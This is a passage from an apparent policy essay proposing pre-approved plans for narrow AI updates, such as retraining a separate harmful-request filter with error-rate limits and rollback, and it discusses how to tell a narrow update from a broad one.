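| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned modification | Retrain the filter on new examples of harmful requests; leave the model's weights, system prompt and tools unchanged |
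| Modification protocol | On a hidden set of new requests, miss no more harmful ones than either the original or the current filter, and block at most one percentage point more of the harmless ones |
| Impact assessment | Security engineers may have more legitimate questions refused; keep the current filter ready so that the company can restore it |

A filter suits pre-approved updates because it is separate from the model, does one job and has measurable error rates. Pre-approval would also let the developer respond to a new attack within hours. The approved plan could also allow the developer to return to the previous version of the model in an emergency, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

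Deciding which updates are narrow is difficult. OpenAI used the system prompt as a safeguard against flattery, but a system prompt can affect every answer. Training a model to refuse more requests alters its weights, which may also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. A plan should therefore define a narrow update by the component it changes, not by the developer's purpose, so that a separate filter counts as narrow but further safety training of the model does not. The plan should still require some broad tests of narrow updates for side effects.

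Such a plan would not cover the largest updates, which are the most likely to bring unforeseen abilities. That is a reasonable division of work, because reviewers who no longer had to examine each new filter would have more time for each new model.
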